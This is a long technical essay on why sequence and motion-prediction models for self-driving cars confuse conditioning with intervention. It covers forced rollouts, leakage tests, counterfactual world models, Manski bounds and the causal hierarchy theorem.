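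The paper also gives a case where the score misleads. Two vehicles in parallel lanes slow down because a traffic light has changed, and they receive a high score although neither is reacting to the other. Tolstaya and colleagues say that their model cannot tell correlation from causation, and they suggest checking how probable a query is before relying on the model's answer. This check would catch plans that drivers rarely carry out, but not the error in the queue. The rear car moves forward 46% of the time, so the plan is ordinary, and conditioning still gives a collision risk of 2.2% instead of 50%.

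### From the log to the planner

The error arises when a planner uses such a model to evaluate its own options. In the usual arrangement, as described in the survey *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025), the model receives the path that the self-driving car actually took during training. In use, it receives candidate paths from a generator, and the planner compares the predicted outcomes. These candidates have the same format as the recorded paths, but they are interventions rather than observations. Comparing many candidates adds to the problem, since the plan with the lowest predicted risk may be the one whose risk the model underestimates most.

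*Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (2026) still writes the prediction of the surrounding vehicles as a distribution given the planner's entire trajectory. The notation alone is not enough to tell whether such a system makes the error, because a network can receive the whole plan at once and still avoid the error if its internal connections prevent later steps of the plan from affecting earlier predictions.

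A planner makes a related mistake when it conditions on a good result instead of a path. Some sequence models choose actions by assuming a high total reward and generating behaviour consistent with it. *Addressing Optimism Bias in Sequence Modeling for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that in driving, the reward depends heavily on things the car cannot control. Assuming a fast, safe journey selects the futures in which other drivers happened to get out of the way, and the actions that fit those futures may be dangerous if the drivers don't move. The paper confirms this bias in a small simulated driving task.

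### Which way the influence runs

Mutual information is symmetric, so an interactivity score is the same whichever vehicle is the query. In the queue, the score is about 0.69 bits (a fair coin toss carries one bit). A planner in the lead car and a planner in the rear car would both get this score, although conditioning is right for the first and badly wrong for the second.

Directed information, which James Massey introduced in 1990, separates the two cases. It adds up, over all steps, how much one agent's actions so far help predict the other's next action, beyond what the other's own past predicts. Tsur and colleagues explain Massey's conservation law, by which the mutual information equals the sum of the directed information each way, with a one-step delay in one direction to avoid double counting. In the queue, all 0.69 bits flow from the lead car to the rear car.

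Raginsky shows that if nothing is hidden, the average gap between the conditional and interventional distributions, measured as the expected logarithm of their ratio, equals the directed information from the other agents' actions to the planner's. Conditioning is therefore wrong to the extent that drivers in the planner's position were reacting to the others. The effect of the planner's car on the others does not add to the gap.

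This quantity is an average over the plans that drivers actually chose, so a rare and aggressive plan hardly affects it. If an engineer uses it to judge whether conditioning is safe for a type of scene, the value can be low even when the error is large for the aggressive plan, which is the one that matters.

### Letting the others react step by step

A forced rollout avoids the error because it never computes the weight. *PRECOG* (Rhinehart, McAllister and colleagues, 2019) introduced an early version for driving. Its model assumes that agents need one step to react to each other, and that each agent's movement at each step depends on the past and on its own random number. To simulate a decision by the robot car, the method fixes that car's random numbers and draws new ones for the other agents. The other drivers can then respond only to positions the robot car has already reached. The robot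 car's path can still adapt to what the others do, because the method fixes its random numbers rather than its positions. This is much like the rule of moving only after the lead car has moved.

In *Conditional Prediction by Simulation for Automated Driving* (2025), the self-driving car follows a fixed path while the simulated vehicles around it react at each step. The paper notes that the car could also adjust its plan during the rollout, but that choosing these adjustments by copying the prediction model's behaviour would be a bad idea. A good prediction model has to reproduce the tailgating and reckless driving that a planner should avoid.

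Engineers who already have a model that predicts in time order do not need to train another one. *INTERACT* (2026) takes SMART, an existing step-by-step traffic model, and makes its predictions depend on the planner's intended path without retraining it or changing its architecture.

Some earlier systems also forced the planner's actions and sampled the other agents' actions, but for a different reason. Tang and colleagues observe that these systems' designers wanted the conditional distribution and used this method as an approximation, because exact computation from a joint model of all the agents was intractable. The approximation was better for planning than the conditional distribution would have been.

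## What do trained driving models show about time order?

MotionLM represents driving as a sequence of tokens, much like text. Every half second, each road user's change in position along two axes becomes one token. The token records how this change differs from the previous one, and because vehicles change speed gradually, a vocabulary of 169 tokens is enough. Eight seconds of driving takes 16 tokens per road user, so a scene with two road users takes 32. Another part of the network supplies context, including the map, the traffic lights and everyone's movements over the past second.

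During training, the network processes a recorded sequence all at once, including the tokens it has to predict. Transformers use an operation called attention to connect positions in a sequence and pass information between them. A mask blocks some of these connections so that the network can't simply copy the tokens it is predicting. In MotionLM, the prediction for a step can use both road users' tokens from earlier steps, but not their tokens from the same step or later ones.

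For a forced rollout, the user fixes the tokens of one agent, the query agent, to match the plan. Because of the mask, a turn planned for second 6 cannot affect what another driver does in second 2.

In a footnote, Seff and colleagues "make no claims that our model is capable of directly modeling causal relationships", because the data are purely observational and may leave out confounders. They claim only that they avoid breaking time order.

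MotionLM kept to time order and still forecast accurately. When the paper appeared, the model ranked first on Waymo's leaderboard for predicting pairs of interacting road users, 6% ahead of the previous best entry on the main score. Predicted road users collided in 4.0% of validation scenes when the model predicted each one separately, but in only 2.9% when they could react to each other every half second. In one scene, a turning car hit a cyclist in the separate predictions but gave way in the joint prediction.

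### The wrong query gets the best score

Seff and colleagues then compared the forced rollout with acausal conditioning. They modified the model so that its prediction for one road user could use the query agent's whole path, including future steps. They ran the comparison on Waymo's interactive validation set, which contains recorded scenes of two interacting road users, and used the path the query agent had actually taken as the query.

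Their main measure was soft mAP (mean average precision). The model outputs up to six possible paths for a road user, each with a probability. The score is high when the most probable paths are close to where the road user actually was after three, five and eight seconds. It is an average over eight kinds of movement, such as turning left or standing still, and a perfect score is 1.

| What the model receives about the query agent's future | Soft mAP | Scenes where all six paths miss | Average error of the closest path |
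|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.3951 | 14.1% | 0.607 m |
| Earlier steps only (forced rollout) | 0.4096 | 13.8% | 0.600 m |
| The whole path (acausal conditioning) | 0.4274 | 13.4% | 0.590 m |

The forced rollout improves soft mAP by 3.7%, and acausal conditioning improves it by 8.2%. An engineer who chose between them by soft mAP would pick acausal conditioning, which gives planners wrong answers.

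The queue of two cars shows why. We can score each method on the 1,000 recorded stops by how often it correctly guesses whether the lead car moved, given what the rear car did. With conditioning, the best guess is that the lead car did the same as the rear car. This is right in the 450 stops where both moved and the 490 where both stayed, or 94% in total. A forced rollout gives the lead car a 50% chance of moving whatever the rear car does. That is the correct probability for a planner in the rear car, but guesses based on it are right in only half of the recorded stops.

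The score measures how well predictions match logged futures, in which the rear driver was watching the lead car, and logs contain no invented plans to test on. Tang and colleagues conclude that a conditional model will always score better than an interventional one if accuracy on logged data is the only measure. This is strictly true only when the models fit perfectly and the score rewards correct probabilities, but those are the conditions in which one would most want to trust the score.

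One such score is the log of the probability that a model gives to the real future. If nothing is hidden, perfect conditioning scores higher than a perfect forced rollout, and the difference equals the directed information from the other road user to the query agent. With the rear car as the query agent, that difference is the queue's full 0.69 bits. MotionLM's scores are only a rough guide to this difference because soft mAP does not measure bits. The query agent's earlier steps produced 45% of the total improvement, and the other 55% appeared only when the model also received the later steps.

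Seff and colleagues say that acausal conditioning scores better largely because it makes predictions that would make no sense as reactions. They give examples but no count. In one recorded scene, two vehicles drive one behind the other, and the model predicts that both will keep their speed. When the researchers made the rear vehicle brake to a stop, the lead vehicle continued as before in the forced rollout but stopped too under acausal conditioning. When they made the lead vehicle brake instead, both methods correctly predicted that the rear vehicle would stop behind it. Testing only cases like the second would not reveal the problem.

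### How much does the end of a plan affect the beginning?

Measuring accuracy cannot reveal the fault, so Tang and colleagues looked for it directly. If a model predicts reactions in time order, the later part of a plan should contribute nothing to predictions about earlier moments. They used nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives, to measure this contribution in Trajectron++, a 2020 model by Salzmann and colleagues.

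Trajectron++ receives the self-driving car's plan through three channels. One feeds the plan to the predictor step by step, which respects time order, and another operates only during training. The third summarises the entire plan and uses the summary to draw a random code before the prediction starts. This code influences every predicted step, including the first, so information about the end of the plan reaches the start of the prediction. Tang and colleagues also built a version of the model with the third channel masked out.

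They divided each six-second plan into three segments of two seconds and considered only the model's accuracy during the first two seconds. Let ν(S) be that accuracy when the model receives the real path for the segments in S and substitutes for the rest. The substitutes come from a model that predicts the self-driving car's path without being given a plan. A segment's Shapley value is the average improvement from adding it, over every order in which the three segments could be added. For the second segment, this is

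φ₂ = ⅓ [ν(2) − ν(none)] + ⅙ [ν(1,2) − ν(1)] + ⅙ [ν(2,3) − ν(3)] + ⅓ [ν(1,2,3) − ν(1,3)]

Lloyd Shapley devised the formula in his work on game theory in the early 1950s to divide a group's winnings according to each member's contribution. Its values always add up to the total improvement.

The table shows how much each segment of the plan reduces final-displacement error, in metres. This error is the distance between the predicted and actual positions at the end of the first two seconds.

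| Version | Seconds 0–2 of the plan | Seconds 2–4 | Seconds 4–6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Trajectron++ | 0.0332 | 0.0117 | 0.0109 |
| Leaking channel masked | 0.0156 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 |

In the original, the plan reduces the error by 5.6 centimetres, and about 40% of this comes from movements that the self-driving car had not yet made. Masking the channel removes that part. It also halves the reduction from the first segment, possibly because the leak operates within segments too, letting the end of the first two seconds influence the prediction for their beginning. Two-second segments are too long to distinguish this leak from legitimate influence.

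The effect is small, averaging a few centimetres, but it varies greatly between scenes. The standard deviations in the original model are roughly five to seven times the averages. Tang and colleagues note that the consequences would appear only in highly interactive situations, which make up a small share of real traffic.

The leak most clearly improved likelihood, which depends on how much probability the model gives to the path the other vehicle actually took. Compared with a version that received no plan, the original improved the likelihood score by 13.4% and the masked version by only 4.8%. The two versions hardly differed on distance measures. For the closest of six predicted paths, both reduced the average error by 6.9%, and the masked version was slightly better at predicting the final position. The leak seems to have made the model more confident without making its closest prediction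 more accurate.

Tang and colleagues propose that benchmarks first reject any model whose later segments have Shapley values above a small threshold, and only then compare accuracy. They describe this as a basic requirement. It is not sufficient, because a model that ignores the plan altogether has a value of zero for every segment and passes.

### Leaks in newer models

The scores from Trajectron++ and MotionLM are out of date, but MotionLM's design has spread. The 2026 survey *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* treats simulators that generate traffic token by token as an established family and credits MotionLM with introducing the approach.

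In *Trajeglish*, Philion, Peng and Fidler developed a similar model at about the same time to simulate up to 128 road users around a self-driving car. They used time order because the simulator does not control the self-driving car and receives each of the car's moves only when the car makes it. The simulated road users therefore have to respond to what has happened so far.

Their tests also show a form of log bias that time order does not remove. In one test, their model controlled a single vehicle while everyone else repeated their recorded movements. The vehicle stayed closer to its own recorded path than it did when the model controlled everyone. The others' recorded movements included reactions to the vehicle's original path, so they leaked information about that path. The leak involves only past movements and would pass the Shapley test, but it makes a simulated driver look more accurate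 than it would be among people responding to what it actually does.

Other systems have reintroduced the original error through instructions to a simulated driver, such as to cut in late in front of another car. *CaFe* (Tung, Phoolari and colleagues, 2026) describes how existing simulators let the instruction reach the other car, either because all the drivers share the same input or because the model passes along paths that nobody has driven yet. The other car slows down before the cut-in is visible and opens a large gap, which removes the danger that the developers wanted to test. CaFe gives the instruction only to the first driver and lets the others respond only to what they could infer from the first car's motion so far. The second car then brakes when the first one cuts in, and the cars behind it brake in turn.

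Some recent predictors still take the self-driving car's future path as an input. The model in *Chatting about Conditional Trajectory Prediction* (2026) needs only a rough path, such as a left turn inferred from an indicator light. Other drivers can see the indicator too, so a path inferred from it may contain little that they don't know. Taking the same rough path from the car's private plan would leak part of that plan to the model.

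Standard benchmarks are unlikely to catch these problems. According to *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy*, most of them score predictions made without any plan for the self-driving car, so they don't test how a model handles one. Newer tests are more relevant. *ReactSim-Bench* (2026) tests reactive behaviour in driving simulators, and *Beyond Simulation* (2025) evaluates simulators on the road users whose presence directly affects the self-driving car. *Beyond Simulation* also reports that many forecasting models are overly sensitive to objects with no causal effect, a fault that a score averaged over everyone in the scene can easily hide.

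### Running several actions from the same moment

A driving log records one future for each moment, the one that followed the action the driver chose. A simulator can also run actions the driver didn't choose. *BranchDrive* (Khanzada, Sridhar and Kwon, 2026) does this in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator.

The researchers first let an automated expert driver, with access to the simulator's internal information, complete a route. They then reran the route twelve times, letting the expert drive as before until a moment just before it had responded to a hazard. From that moment, they imposed a different action in each rerun for 2.5 seconds: accelerating straight ahead, braking, steering left or steering right, each at three strengths. Together with the expert's own run, this gives 13 futures for each situation. Because every action occurs in every situation, the action is independent of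 the situation, which removes the bias that favours conditioning in ordinary logs.

The 13 runs do not start from exactly the same state. Khanzada and colleagues replayed each route from the beginning with the same settings and random seed instead of restoring a saved copy of the simulation, so other vehicles could end up in slightly different places. They discarded situations in which the runs had drifted apart or an action had not followed its specification, which left 606 of 2,467. In the test data, 94.6% of the comparisons between an imposed action and the expert's run passed the similarity check, below the researchers' target of 98%.

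The researchers also checked whether a model could predict an action from the moments before it, which would be possible if those moments differed systematically between runs. They trained classifiers to do this, and none did detectably better than chance (one in 13). Even so, they do not claim to have measured exact causal effects.

| What the model receives | Average error in the car's predicted path |
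|---|---|
| Action only | 4.90 m |
| History only | 4.24 m |
| History and action | 2.20 m |

A model that receives both the history and the action is about twice as accurate as one that receives either alone. But its predictions for the 13 actions varied only about 65% as much as the real outcomes, so they understate the effect of the choice. The action with the best predicted outcome, judged by distance from others, progress and comfort, was the best of the 13 in 39% of test situations, while the expert's action was the best in 13%.

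Safety was harder to establish. On average, the chosen actions brought the car 3.3 centimetres closer to other road users than the expert's did. Covering most of the model's errors required a safety margin of 7.5 metres, and when Khanzada and colleagues added it, the planner rejected every alternative to the expert's action.

BranchDrive therefore tests interventions better than any log, but it has two gaps. First, the predicted path is the self-driving car's own. Other drivers' reactions affect the scores only through measures such as the smallest distance between vehicles and the projected time to a collision, and all the models predicted that time poorly. Second, the models trained on all 13 futures, so they learned from interventions. To test a forced rollout from an observational model, researchers would have to train the model only on the expert's runs and score it on the other twelve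 futures.

### What would happen and what would have happened

Simulators can also estimate what would have happened on a particular occasion if a car had acted differently, which people often confuse with the effect of an intervention. A planner at the back of the queue faces a 50% risk of a collision if its car moves forward. But if an investigator's recording of one stop shows that the lead car stayed still while the rear car waited, the rear car would certainly have hit it by moving forward. If the recording instead shows the lead car moving off, the risk would have been zero.

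The investigator's question is a counterfactual: what would have happened, in an episode that someone has already observed, if one action had been different. Pearl places it above seeing and doing on what he calls the ladder of causation. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?*, set out the difference for self-driving cars. Let H be the history before the action, a′ the alternative action, F what the recording went on to show, and w the full state of the world, including whatever the cameras missed. Then

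Intervention: P(Y | H, do(a′)) = Σ P(Y | w, a′) · P(w | H)

Counterfactual: P(Y under a′ | H, F) = Σ P(Y | w, a′) · P(w | H, F)

As with seeing and doing, only the weights on the possible worlds differ. The counterfactual calculation uses the recording to narrow down which world it came from, a step called abduction. It then changes the action and predicts the outcome in that world. A planner cannot do this because the future it is predicting has not happened yet. The calculation is useful after a crash, to work out whether braking earlier would have prevented it.

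The terms "intervention" and "counterfactual" are often used loosely. For example, *CausalDriveBench* (2026) asks models to predict a car's path if a pedestrian stepped into the road during a left turn. It labels this task an intervention but describes the situation as a "counterfactual scenario" in the prompt.

Zhang and colleagues object to similar claims about driving world models, which generate video of what a car's camera would show after a given action. Developers have said that several of these models can reason counterfactually, although the models receive only the history and the action. The output is also not always the effect of an intervention, because a logged action can carry information about the world that is not in the history, as the rear car's action does in the queue.

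To measure the gap, the researchers built 186 short scenes in CARLA in which another vehicle emerges from a side street, cuts in or brakes. They recorded each scene, then reran it with the self-driving car accelerating, slowing down or stopping instead. A third run kept this altered driving but left out the other vehicle's manoeuvre. They scored each generated video on a scale where 1 means it matches the second run, which is the true counterfactual, and 0 means it matches the third.

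Two existing models, Vista and DrivingWorld, scored 0.38 and 0.31. Their videos often looked convincing but left out the vehicle that appeared in the recording. When the researchers moved the recorded images into the new camera position and had the same models fill in only the missing areas, the scores rose to 0.70 and 0.67. The images had to come from the right moment. A simplified version of the method scored only about 0.4 with a recording from half a second earlier.

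The low scores are not evidence that the models are wrong about interventions. If a car waiting in a side street pulls out half the time, a perfect interventional model will leave it waiting in half of its videos, whatever the car did in the recording. Both models were also given simulated images unlike their training images, which may have lowered their scores.

The benchmark also does not test reactions. The other vehicles follow fixed scripts for the one second that each model has to predict. Zhang and colleagues justify this by noting that drivers need about a second to respond. Over a longer period, their method would preserve behaviour that the new action should have changed. For example, if the car slowed down, a pedestrian who would have stopped in response would instead keep crossing the road, as in the recording.

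## Why can observational data not tell us what an intervention would do?

Predicting in time order fixes the error in the queue of cars because the log contains everything that matters there. It didn't fix the error in the barometer example, where the records left out the pressure and the forced rollout gave a 55% chance of a storm instead of 25%. No increase in model size or in the number of records is guaranteed to reveal the missing cause, as an example with two very small worlds proves.

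### Two worlds with the same data

In the copying world, X is the result of a fair coin toss, and Y copies X. In the hidden-coin world, an unrecorded fair coin U sets both X and Y to the same value. X comes before Y in both worlds.

| | Copying world | Hidden-coin world |
|---|---|---|
| Records with X = 0 and Y = 0 | 50% | 50% |
| Records with X = 1 and Y = 1 | 50% | 50% |
| Records where X and Y differ | None | None |
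| Chance that Y = 1 after someone sets X to 1 | 100% | 50% |

Any procedure that estimates the last row from a set of records, whether it is a statistical test or a neural network with a trillion parameters, has the same distribution of outputs in both worlds, because the records have the same distribution in both. If it outputs "100%" in 99 out of 100 runs in the copying world, it does so equally often in the hidden-coin world, where that is wrong. More records do not help, because they also have the same distribution in both worlds.

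Training loss cannot distinguish the two worlds either, because its minimum is the same in both. The best possible model needs one bit per record to encode X and none to encode Y, which is certain once X is known. In both worlds, a sequence model that reaches this minimum gives a 100% chance of Y = 1 after a forced X = 1. Its factorisation does not include U, so it treats all data as if they came from a copying world.

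The proof also works when the two variables are not perfectly correlated. In *Uniform consistency in causal inference*, Robins, Scheines and colleagues (2003) show how a hidden cause can produce any joint distribution of two yes-or-no variables when neither variable affects the other. The hidden cause has one value for each of the four combinations of the two variables, and that value sets them both.

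If we leave out the road surface, the records of the 10,000 journeys in the early-braking example are consistent with three different effects of early braking. Drivers braked early and skidded on 556 journeys, braked early without skidding on 2,044, skidded without early braking on 460, and did neither on 6,940. Each journey could belong to one of four hidden types, in those proportions, with the type alone determining both the braking and the skid. Early braking would then have no effect, and 10.2% of journeys would end in a skid whatever the drivers did. The same records could also come from a world with no hidden factors, where early braking more than triples the risk of a skid. In the world of the original example, early braking nearly halves that risk.

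A lack of correlation can be equally misleading. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, give a case in which half the patients receive a treatment and half of each group recover. The treatment may be useless. But the same records would result from four equally common types of patient:

| Type of patient | Gets the treatment in the records | Recovers if treated | Recovers if untreated |
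|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | Yes |
| D | No | Yes | No |

Treating everyone would raise the recovery rate from 50% to 75%. The records show no benefit because the only patients who would benefit, type D, never get the treatment.

### What the data alone do establish

The data do rule out some answers. Suppose we want the probability that Y = 1 if someone sets X to x. In the cases where X was already x, setting it changes nothing, so the records show the outcome. In the remaining cases, X took some other value, and the records do not show what would have happened under x. Let q be the unknown share of those cases in which Y would have been 1. Then

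P(Y = 1 | do(x)) = P(x, Y = 1) + [1 − P(x)] · q

Since q can be anything from 0 to 1,

P(x, Y = 1) ≤ P(Y = 1 | do(x)) ≤ P(x, Y = 1) + 1 − P(x)

The economist Charles Manski published these bounds in 1990, and James Robins derived similar ones at about the same time. *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) explains that they are sharp, meaning every value between them is consistent with the data. For the coins, the lower bound is 0.5, which the hidden-coin world attains, and the upper bound is 1, which the copying world attains.

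The width of the range is 1 − P(x), so the rarer the action, the less we can learn about it from the records. *A Graphical Criterion for Linear Causal Bounds* (2026) gives a case with three treatments in which the chance of a good outcome under one of them lies between 0.158 and 0.730. In another case, with four treatments, only 14% of the records contain the treatment of interest, and the range is 0.023 to 0.882.

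From braking records that omit the road surface, we can conclude only that the risk of a skid is between 5.6% and 79.6% if everyone brakes early, and between 4.6% and 30.6% if nobody does. Early braking could therefore lower the risk by up to 25 percentage points or raise it by up to 75. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) points out that this range is always half as long as the range we would have with no data. For a yes-or-no action and outcome, it also always includes zero, so observational data alone can never establish that the action has an effect, however strong the correlation. If we assume that early braking never causes a skid, the range shrinks to a reduction in risk of 0 to 25 points, but the records provide no support for that assumption.

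A forced rollout gives a single number because it fills in q by assuming that the cases in which X took another value would have turned out like those in which X was x. For the braking records, this implies that the drivers who did not brake early would have had a 21.4% risk of skidding if they had. The true figure is 2.8%, because most of them were on dry roads. The records cannot rule out either figure, because they are consistent with any q between 0 and 1.

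*Causal Falsification of Digital Twins* (2023) applies Manski's bounds to simulators of real processes, such as a patient's response to treatment. A simulator whose predictions fall outside the bounds must be wrong. A sequence model that fits the records perfectly always passes this test, whatever the records leave out, because some value of q always matches its prediction.

### Ten actions in a row

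The bounds become almost useless for long sequences. Suppose people make ten yes-or-no decisions in a row and all 1,024 combinations are equally common. Only one record in 1,024 then follows any particular sequence, so the gap between the bounds for the final outcome is 1 − 1/1,024, or about 99.9%. A million records would include about 977 that followed the sequence. Even if all 977 ended well, forcing everyone to follow it could lead to a good outcome in anywhere from 0.1% to 100% of cases.

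The range widens with each action in the rollout. Its width is 1/2 for an event that follows one action, 3/4 after two actions, and 1 − 1/2ᵏ after k actions.

These bounds also cover only averages over everyone with the same starting situation. *Causal Falsification of Digital Twins* explains that they cannot be narrowed to cases that develop in a particular way after the forced actions begin. A doctor could use them to bound survival under a planned sequence of two treatments, but not survival among the patients whose cell count would fall after the first. If a patient received something else first, the records do not show whether their cell count would have fallen after the planned treatment.

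### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues proved a general version of the limit. They start from a structural causal model, which consists of a rule for each variable and a probability distribution over the outside influences that enter the rules. A complete model determines the answer to every question on Pearl's ladder, about seeing, doing and counterfactuals. They define one level as collapsing to a lower one if every model that gives the same answers as the true model to all the lower-level questions also does so for all the higher-level questions. If doing collapsed to seeing, any model that matched the observational distribution would correctly predict every intervention.

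The causal hierarchy theorem shows that the levels almost never collapse. "Almost never" means that models with a collapse can exist, but a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution over all possible models has zero probability of being one, just as a random number between 0 and 1 has zero probability of being exactly one half.

In the step from seeing to doing, however, every model has an alternative that gives the same observational data but different answers about some intervention. If the variables depend on each other, a single hidden cause can produce all of the dependence, as in the hidden-coin world. If they are independent, hidden influences can conceal an effect, as in the table of patients.

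The "almost" is needed only for the step from doing to counterfactuals. The copying world is one exception, because once experiments there show that Y always follows X, we know what would have happened on any particular toss.

The theorem implies that observational data leave some question about interventions open, but particular questions can still have definite answers. If we know that X comes before Y, for example, we know that setting Y will not change X. We also cannot tell from the theorem how large the error from a hidden cause will be. Bareinboim and colleagues warn against reading it as a general proof that causal inference is impossible, since it concerns data without assumptions. Much of their field studies identification, which means showing that the observational distribution and stated assumptions together determine the answer to a causal question.

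For the step from doing to counterfactuals, no statistical test could confirm that the world is one of the exceptions, even with unlimited experiments and a known time order. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) proves this without using a smooth distribution over mechanisms. The proof therefore addresses the objection that nature doesn't draw its mechanisms at random, so a probability of zero under such a distribution may mean little. The objection doesn't apply to the step from seeing to doing, which has no exceptions.

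### Why a better network does not help

A neural network large enough to approximate any function may still not learn the true mechanisms, however much observational data it is trained on. Xia, Lee and colleagues (2021) show why in *The Causal-Neural Connection*. They define a neural causal model, in which a network computes each variable from its direct causes and random numbers. Several variables can share the same random number, so the model can represent hidden common causes.

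"The Causal-Neural Connection" proves that for every structural causal model with finitely many possible values, some neural causal model matches it on all three levels. But the hierarchy theorem also holds for these networks, so matching the observational data almost never determines the other two levels. One network can represent the copying world by computing Y from X, and another can represent the hidden-coin world by computing both from a shared random number. Both fit the records equally well, so training on the records gives no basis for choosing between them.

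This theorem shows that a network's good fit to observational data is no evidence that its answer about an intervention is right. The answer can still be right, as it is even for an ordinary sequence model in the copying world. The theorem does not apply to networks that receive more than observational data. Xia and colleagues quote Pearl's remark that deep-learning systems "will never be able to answer questions about interventions", but Pearl limits it to systems that have only observational data and no causal model. When Xia and colleagues gave their networks a causal graph, including which variables might share a hidden cause, they could determine whether the data fixed the effect of an intervention and, if so, estimate it.

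### Can patterns of independence reveal a cause?

Researchers in causal discovery, the field that infers causal graphs from data, object that the two-coin proof uses too few variables. With three or more, the pattern of which variables are independent of which can sometimes reveal that one causes another, even if there may be hidden common causes.

Suppose we record a traffic light, then whether the lead car moves, then whether the car behind it moves. The light helps predict whether the rear car moves, but it stops helping once we know whether the lead car moved. This is evidence against the idea that the two cars move together only because of something unrecorded, such as a police officer waving traffic through. Suppose there were such an officer, the lead car moved if the light was green or the officer waved, and the rear driver watched only the officer. If the lead car moved on a red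 light, the officer must have waved, so the rear car would move too. If it moved on a green light, the officer may not have waved, so the rear car might not move. The light would therefore still help predict the rear car's movement even when we knew that the lead car had moved.

Robins and colleagues state the general rule for drawing a causal conclusion from purely observational data. Suppose that X, Y and Z occur in that order and that each pair is dependent. Suppose also that X and Z become independent once Y is known, while the other two pairs remain dependent once the third variable is known. Then Y causes Z, even if the analysis allows for a hidden common cause of Y and Z and another of X and Z.

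Inferring a causal graph from observational data requires an assumption called faithfulness, which says that variables are independent only because arrows are missing from the graph and never because effects cancel out. Robins and colleagues give an example where effects do cancel. Smoking has an effect of 0.72 on a measure of disease, both measured in standard deviations, and a hidden factor has an effect of 0.9 on smoking and −0.8 on the disease. The correlation between smoking and disease is then 0.72 + 0.9 × (−0.8) = 0, even though smoking has a large effect.

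The usual defence of faithfulness is that effects are very unlikely to cancel exactly. If their strengths come from a smooth distribution, the probability of exact cancellation is zero. Robins and colleagues add that statisticians already rely on faithfulness when they drop a variable from a study because its regression coefficient is close to zero.

The defence is weaker for records of behaviour, because people often cancel influences on purpose. A driver trying to hold a steady speed presses the accelerator harder uphill. If the driver does this perfectly, the speed never changes, so it has no correlation with either the accelerator or the slope, though both affect it. This violates faithfulness, and the violation gets worse as the driver gets better at holding the speed steady.

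Even where faithfulness holds, it is often not enough to determine whether an action has an effect. Suppose we observe only an action X and a later outcome Y, which may share a hidden cause. If X and Y are independent, we can conclude that X does not affect Y. If they are dependent, we cannot tell whether X affects Y, because graphs with and without an arrow from X to Y fit equally well. This is the case for the two coins, and for the barometer when the pressure is missing. In the traffic example, the pattern disappears if the rear driver also watches the light.

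Many methods for discovering causes in time series get around this problem by assuming that the data include every common cause. Butler and colleagues compare nine representative methods, seven of which make this assumption. One of the seven is Granger causality, in which one series counts as a cause of another if its past improves predictions of the other beyond what the rest of the data provide. A sequence model can be used to measure that improvement, but if the records left out air pressure, the barometer needle would count as a cause of storms.

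### No sample size is large enough

Hidden confounders also affect how far we can trust a conclusion drawn from a finite sample. Robins and colleagues studied this for variables whose time order is known, as it usually is in a sequence model. Two of Robins's three co-authors, Richard Scheines and Peter Spirtes, had helped develop the discovery methods the paper examined.

A statistical test can be consistent in two senses. It is pointwise consistent if, for any particular true distribution, the chance of a wrong conclusion goes to zero as the sample grows. It is uniformly consistent if someone who does not know the true distribution can choose a sample size in advance that makes the chance of a wrong conclusion small, at least when the effect is not tiny. Only uniform consistency gives a guarantee for a finite sample.

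| Situation, with time order known | Pointwise consistent test | Uniformly consistent test |
|---|---|---|
| Confounder recorded, with a few possible values | Exists | Exists |
| Confounder may be hidden, testing for no effect | Exists under faithfulness | Does not exist |
| Confounder may be hidden, only the action and outcome recorded, testing for a particular non-zero effect | Does not exist | Does not exist |
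| Confounders may be hidden, an earlier variable also recorded (like the traffic light), testing for a particular non-zero effect | Exists under faithfulness | Does not exist |
| Randomised action | Exists | Exists |

The table leaves out tests that always answer "no conclusion", which are never wrong but are useless.

The uniform guarantee fails because faithfulness permits near-cancellations. If the effect of smoking in the example is 0.71 instead of 0.72, the correlation is −0.01. In a sample of 10,000 people, chance alone typically produces a correlation about that large, so a researcher relying on a test would usually conclude that smoking does nothing. A sample of a million people would be enough to detect this correlation, but not the one left by an effect of 0.7199. For every sample size, there is a faithful world with a large effect that the test would probably miss.

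Robins and colleagues also prove that no confidence interval for the effect can both maintain its stated coverage and exclude the wrong values as the sample grows. Recording other variables can restore the pointwise guarantee but not the uniform one. For a common family of linear models, they show that no choice of additional variables allows a uniformly consistent test as long as hidden causes remain possible.

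A Bayesian can reply that near-cancellations are rare and matter less as the sample grows, because they must be closer to exact to escape detection. This argument depends on what the analyst believed about confounding beforehand. It works if the analyst gave a fixed, reasonable probability to there being no hidden confounding. If that probability is very small relative to the sample size, the analysis never reaches a conclusion.

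Zhang and Spirtes (2003), in *Strong Faithfulness and Uniform Consistency in Causal Inference*, propose two stronger versions of faithfulness that make standard discovery methods uniformly consistent, even when the time order is unknown. *A Uniformly Consistent Estimator of Causal Effects* continues this work. These results deal with near-cancellations, but the stronger assumptions, like faithfulness itself, need a justification from outside the data. Johnston, Ong and Williamson (2025) write in *Decision making, symmetry and structure* that no widely accepted principle of discovery always yields a single causal graph, and that the available data usually fit graphs with very different implications for interventions.

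They also point out that a correct graph may not be enough to predict the result of an action. In their example, a novelist uses sales records to choose between writing romance and science fiction. In the records, a book's genre is whatever the bookseller calls it. Someone who has only ever written science fiction may produce a poor romance, and a cunning author could write a science fiction novel that the bookseller's algorithm labels as romance. Both books would be recorded as romance, but the graph gives little reason to expect the same sales.

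Robins and colleagues show that even when the records contain every confounder, if a confounder is continuous or has very many possible values, no uniformly consistent test exists unless the analyst assumes something about how smoothly the outcome or the action depends on it. For a sequence model, the recorded history serves as the confounder, and in driving or medicine almost every history is unique. The model therefore has to predict an action's effect from what happened after similar histories, and the data alone do not determine which histories count as similar.

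## What goes wrong when a model acts and a confounder stays hidden?

In a forced rollout, a person chooses the action and the model only predicts what follows. Engineers also use sequence models to choose actions. They train a model on records of an expert, sample the next action from its predictions and carry it out. They then add the action and its result to the model's input before sampling again. If the expert acted on something the records leave out, the model's later predictions treat each action it generated as evidence about the missing fact. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues call this self-delusion in *Shaking the foundations* (2021), a report from the AI company DeepMind.

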